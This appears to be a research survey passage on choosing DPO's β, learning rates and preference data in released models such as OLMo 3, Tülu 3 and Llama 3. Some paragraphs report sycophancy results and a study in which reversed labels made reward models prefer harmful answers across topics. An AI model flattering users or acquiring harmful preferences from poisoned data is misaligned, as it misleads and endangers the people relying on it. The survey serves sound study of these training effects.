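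The same loss can reduce sycophancy when the data favour disagreement. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) trained two models on 1,000 pairs in which the preferred response contradicted a user's wrong opinion, at an untuned β of 0.1. The sycophancy rate fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. However, the labels don't always determine the outcome. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, training meant to increase refusals reduced them at the same β.

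Training on harmful answers in some subjects can affect a model's preferences in others. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reversed the labels on pairs from eight areas of advice, including medicine, law and home safety, so that the harmful answer was marked as chosen. A Llama-based reward model trained on these pairs also came to prefer harmful answers when the questions were general, while a benign control did not. The study compared reward models with language models trained by DPO and by supervised fine-tuning, but it varied the data and the method, not β.

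### The few runs that vary β

A comparison by Blank and colleagues suggests that lowering β does not necessarily increase sycophancy. They trained 24 models with a low β and a high learning rate on 25,000-pair subsets. All 24 were less sycophantic than two models trained with OLMo 3's settings on subsets of the same size. But the low-β runs also cut every response to its first 20 tokens, so β may have contributed little to the difference.

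Pollanen varied only β and measured sycophancy among other outcomes, but the sycophancy results are close to uninformative. Mistral's average score for resisting false claims was 1.09 at β = 0.0005, −1.81 at 0.001 and 1.56 at 0.002, where a positive score means the model favoured the correct answer. The scores of five runs at β = 0.006 that differed only in random seed had a standard deviation of about 0.9. The score fell from 1.30 at β = 0.015 to −0.09 at β = 0.1, which is also hard to distinguish from chance with one run per value. The score averages two items, one about a flat earth and one about false arithmetic, and these tended to move in opposite directions as β changed.

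## What developers report from training released models

Published values of β for released models range from 0.1 to 5. The largest values are used with a different version of the loss, and they regularize less than the smallest values on responses of ordinary length.

Zephyr's developers used β = 0.1 in 2023. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used the same value in *OLMo* (2024), as did Meta in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Ai2 then switched to a length-normalized loss with β = 5 in *Tulu 3* (2024) and kept both the loss and the β value in *Olmo 3* (2025).

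| Model | Loss | β | Learning rate | Amount of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | DPO | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 epochs |
| Llama 3 | DPO with likelihood term, weight 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | repeated rounds |
| Tülu 3 8B | length-normalized DPO | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 epoch |
| Tülu 3 70B | length-normalized DPO | 5 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 epoch |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | length-normalized DPO | 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 epoch, 260,000 pairs |
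| OLMo 3 7B Think | length-normalized DPO | 5 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 epoch, 150,000 pairs |
| OLMo 3 32B Think | length-normalized DPO | 5 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 epoch, 200,000 pairs |

All five rows with β = 5 come from one laboratory, which probably reused its earlier choice, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five independent ones.

Other developers disclose less. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a preference stage that uses Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), a variant of DPO, but gives neither β nor a learning rate. Lambert adds two models from late 2025: NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, which combines DPO with a second offline loss, and Liquid AI's LFM2, which uses length-normalized DPO. Lambert thinks most laboratories now have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance, so published DPO recipes may not represent what the strongest models use.

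### Converting a length-normalized β

Ordinary DPO adds up the log-ratios of all the tokens in a response. The length-normalized version divides each response's total by its number of tokens, |y|, which gives the loss

−log σ((β/|y_w|) · log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − (β/|y_l|) · log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)))

*Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses both versions, with β = 5 for the normalized one.

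If both responses have 300 tokens, β = 5 multiplies the margin Δ by 5/300, or about 0.017, which is a sixth of the value in Llama 3. The table gives the conversion for other lengths and the margin at which the loss predicts a 73% preference.

| Tokens in each response | β = 5 converted to summed log-probabilities | Margin for a 73% prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 10 nats |
| 300 | 0.017 | 60 nats |
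| 1,000 | 0.005 | 200 nats |
| 5,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 nats |

β = 5 matches the older value of 0.1 only for very short answers. The OLMo 3 Think models trained on reasoning traces, with limits of 8,000 or 16,000 tokens per sequence, so the same β of 5 constrained whole responses much more loosely than in ordinary chat. The margin per token, however, is 0.2 nats in every row. The regularization is therefore equally strong if one measures deviation per token, but a hundred times weaker if one measures it per response.

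When the two responses differ in length, no single converted value applies to both. If the chosen response has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 200, the coefficients are 0.0125 and 0.025, so the loss pushes the rejected response's total log-probability down twice as hard as it pushes the chosen one's up. This doesn't necessarily lower the chosen response's probability. If a response's gradient grows in proportion to its length, the ratio of the two pushes equals the target ratio in Chen and colleagues' reward calibration.

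The conversion also shows that two results that seem far apart are close. Mahadik and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the preference data from OLMo 3 Instruct, and it did best at β = 0.01 with a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶. Ai2 trained its 7-billion-parameter Instruct model at the same learning rate with β = 5, which converts to 0.01 for responses of 500 tokens. The agreement is only approximate, since 0.01 was the lowest β that Mahadik and colleagues tried.

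### Learning rates and steps

A converted β still doesn't show how far a model moved. With an optimizer such as AdamW, step size depends little on the size of the gradient, so the learning rate times the number of steps gives a rough limit on how far the parameters can move. OLMo 3 used batches of 128 pairs, so the 7B Instruct model took about 2,030 steps and the 7B Think model about 1,170. Multiplying by the learning rate gives 0.002 for Instruct and 0.00009 for Think. The Instruct model's parameters could therefore move about 22 times as far, although the table lists β = 5 for both runs.

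Llama 3's learning rate was 20 times that of Tülu 3 8B, so Llama 3's larger converted β is not evidence that it stayed closer to its reference model.

Developers don't share a rule for choosing the learning rate either. According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), Hugging Face got the best results from preference training at about a tenth of the rate for supervised fine-tuning. Meta used the same rate for both stages in its largest models. The preference training rate was a quarter of the fine-tuning rate for OLMo 7B and an eightieth for OLMo 3 7B Instruct. Some of this spread comes from differences in batch size between the stages.

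The better learning rate can change with the preference data, even within a single project. Tülu 3 70B had an average score of 72.7 when trained on one data mix at 5 × 10⁻⁷, and 71.2 at 2 × 10⁻⁷. On the final mix, it scored 71.1 at 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 74.4 at 2 × 10⁻⁷. In controlled grid experiments, settings likewise did not transfer reliably between datasets or model sizes.

### The ablation behind β = 5

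*Tulu 3* is unusual in publishing runs that vary β. For these runs, Ai2 trained an early version of the 8B model on UltraFeedback and averaged its scores over a set of benchmarks. The third column assumes responses of 300 tokens.

| Loss | β | Converted β | Learning rate | Epochs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model before DPO | – | – | – | – | 55.7 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 |
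| Length-normalized | 2 | 0.007 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalized | 5 | 0.017 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalized | 10 | 0.033 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized | 15 | 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalized | 5 | 0.017 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalized | 5 | 0.017 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 57.3 |

In the three-epoch runs at the higher learning rate, DPO with β = 2 lowered the score. Raising β to 15 gained 8.9 points, which only brought the score back to its level before DPO. At β = 5, training for one epoch instead of three gained 3.9 points and cutting the learning rate to a fifth gained 2.7, both more than the 2.3 gained by tripling β. This pattern is consistent with the runs having been overtrained, and with earlier stopping preserving more of the useful change than a larger β did.

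Ai2 concluded that only the length-normalized loss improved on the starting model. The runs are weak evidence for normalization, because Ai2 tried ordinary DPO at only one setting, with three epochs. Ordinary DPO scored 55.2, within half a point of the two best normalized runs at the same learning rate and number of epochs. It might also have improved on the starting model if trained for one epoch. Ai2 appears to have run each setting only once, so the small differences may be noise.

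Ai2's later work tested fewer values of β. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which introduced OLMo 3's method of building pairs, tuned its main analysis runs over β = 5 and β = 10 and over learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 × 10⁻⁷. For OLMo 3, Ai2 fixed β at 5 and varied the learning rate and the number of pairs. Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on the AIME mathematics competition were still rising. Ai2 treats this as a reason for early stopping, so its recipe relies on the amount of training for much of the control usually attributed to β.

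### Problems and remedies

Meta excluded formatting tokens from the DPO loss for Llama 3, including those that end a response. When the loss included these tokens, models could repeat the end of an answer or stop abruptly. Since the end token appears in both responses of a pair, DPO raises its probability after one text and lowers it after the other, whatever the value of β. Lai and colleagues later found a related failure in therapy models they trained.

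*Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes a mask nearly opposite to Meta's that was used to train Ling, a 300-billion-parameter model. The loss counted only the format-specific parts of each response, so that it would train the format without penalizing valid reasoning in a rejected response. Meta's mask suited a different purpose, protecting the format while training on content.

The Ling team and Meta both added a likelihood term to the DPO objective. The Ling team wanted to stop chosen responses from losing probability, and Meta followed the work on reasoning by Pang and colleagues. Lambert shows the same drop in probability in a run with a one-billion-parameter OLMo model.

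Llama 3's weight of 0.2 on the likelihood term, like β, is hard to interpret without knowing whether the loss sums or averages over tokens. At the start of training with β = 0.1, DPO raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, each with a weight of 0.05. A likelihood term summed over tokens increases the weight on the chosen response to 0.25, five times the weight on the rejected one. Averaged over 300 tokens, the term adds only about 0.0007, which barely changes the balance. It would matter more later, because DPO's weights shrink as the margin grows. At a margin of 50 nats, the averaged term would double the weight on the chosen response.

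OLMo 3's loss has no likelihood term, and its preference data suggest a reason to leave one out. The chosen responses for the Think models came from Qwen3-32B, and further supervised fine-tuning on that model's reasoning made OLMo 3 worse. The same responses became useful when Ai2 paired them with much worse ones from Qwen3-0.6B. A likelihood term would have rewarded OLMo 3 for imitating the Qwen3-32B responses, as the supervised fine-tuning had. Meta's pairs came from the best models of its own earlier rounds, so imitating the chosen responses was probably less risky. Controlled tests of the likelihood term have also given mixed results.

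The failure Ai2 describes in most detail involved its preference data. Ai2 replaced the models and judge behind its older preference pairs with stronger ones, but the average score of a development version of OLMo 3 did not improve (55.4, compared with 55.5 for the old data). Ai2 suspected that all the responses had become so good that the chosen and rejected ones differed too little. Adding weaker models and always rejecting the worst response raised the average to 57.4, and combining these pairs with the Qwen pairs raised it to 60.4.

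To control response length, Ai2 filtered the chat and multi-turn pairs so that the two responses differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered some mathematics scores after DPO, but the staff who tried the models preferred the shorter answers, and the 7B model ended up better after reinforcement learning. The Ling team instead tried a length penalty in the loss and found that ordinary DPO did better, especially in mathematics and coding, where answers sometimes need to be long to include the necessary steps.

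Hugging Face chose APO for SmolLM3 because it was more stable and did better in internal tests. After post-training, the model was worse at handling long texts. Hugging Face traced this mainly to an earlier stage of reasoning training, and noted that the APO data stopped at 24,000 tokens. It recovered the lost performance by averaging the parameters of the APO models, weighted 0.9, with those of a checkpoint from before supervised fine-tuning, weighted 0.1. The averaging pulled the model back towards an earlier one, as regularization is meant to do, but it was done after training and did not use β.

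### What a released recipe is evidence for

A published recipe shows that a combination of data, loss and settings produced a model its developers were willing to release. The results for OLMo 3 7B Instruct are good evidence for its combination. During the DPO stage, its AlpacaEval score rose from 21.8 to 43.3 and its MATH score from 65.1 to 79.6. The 7B Think model also solved more AIME problems after DPO than before, even with 32 attempts at each, so training had not narrowed the range of its solutions enough to cancel the gain in accuracy.

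Some scores fell in the same stage. The Think model dropped from 94.4 to 92.4 on MATH and from 77.9 to 75.9 on IFEval, and the 32B Instruct model's safety score dropped from 92.1 to 88.9. No run at another β shows whether stronger regularization would have prevented these losses or only reduced the gains. Ai2 then removed the KL penalty for the reinforcement learning stage and reported that this caused no overoptimization. The β used in DPO therefore doesn't limit how far the released models moved from their fine-tuned starting points.

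Developers also choose what to publish. In Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, the SmolLM3 team writes that "polished post-training papers don't capture the late-night surprises". In one case, a bug deleted every system message from the training data, and the team found it by talking to the model. A reader who saw only the settings and final scores could easily have blamed the loss function for the problem.

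Developers can report only the failures they test for. An outside group, Blank and colleagues, traced OLMo 3 7B's rise in sycophancy to the Qwen pairs. Ai2 credits the contrast in those pairs with much of the improvement.
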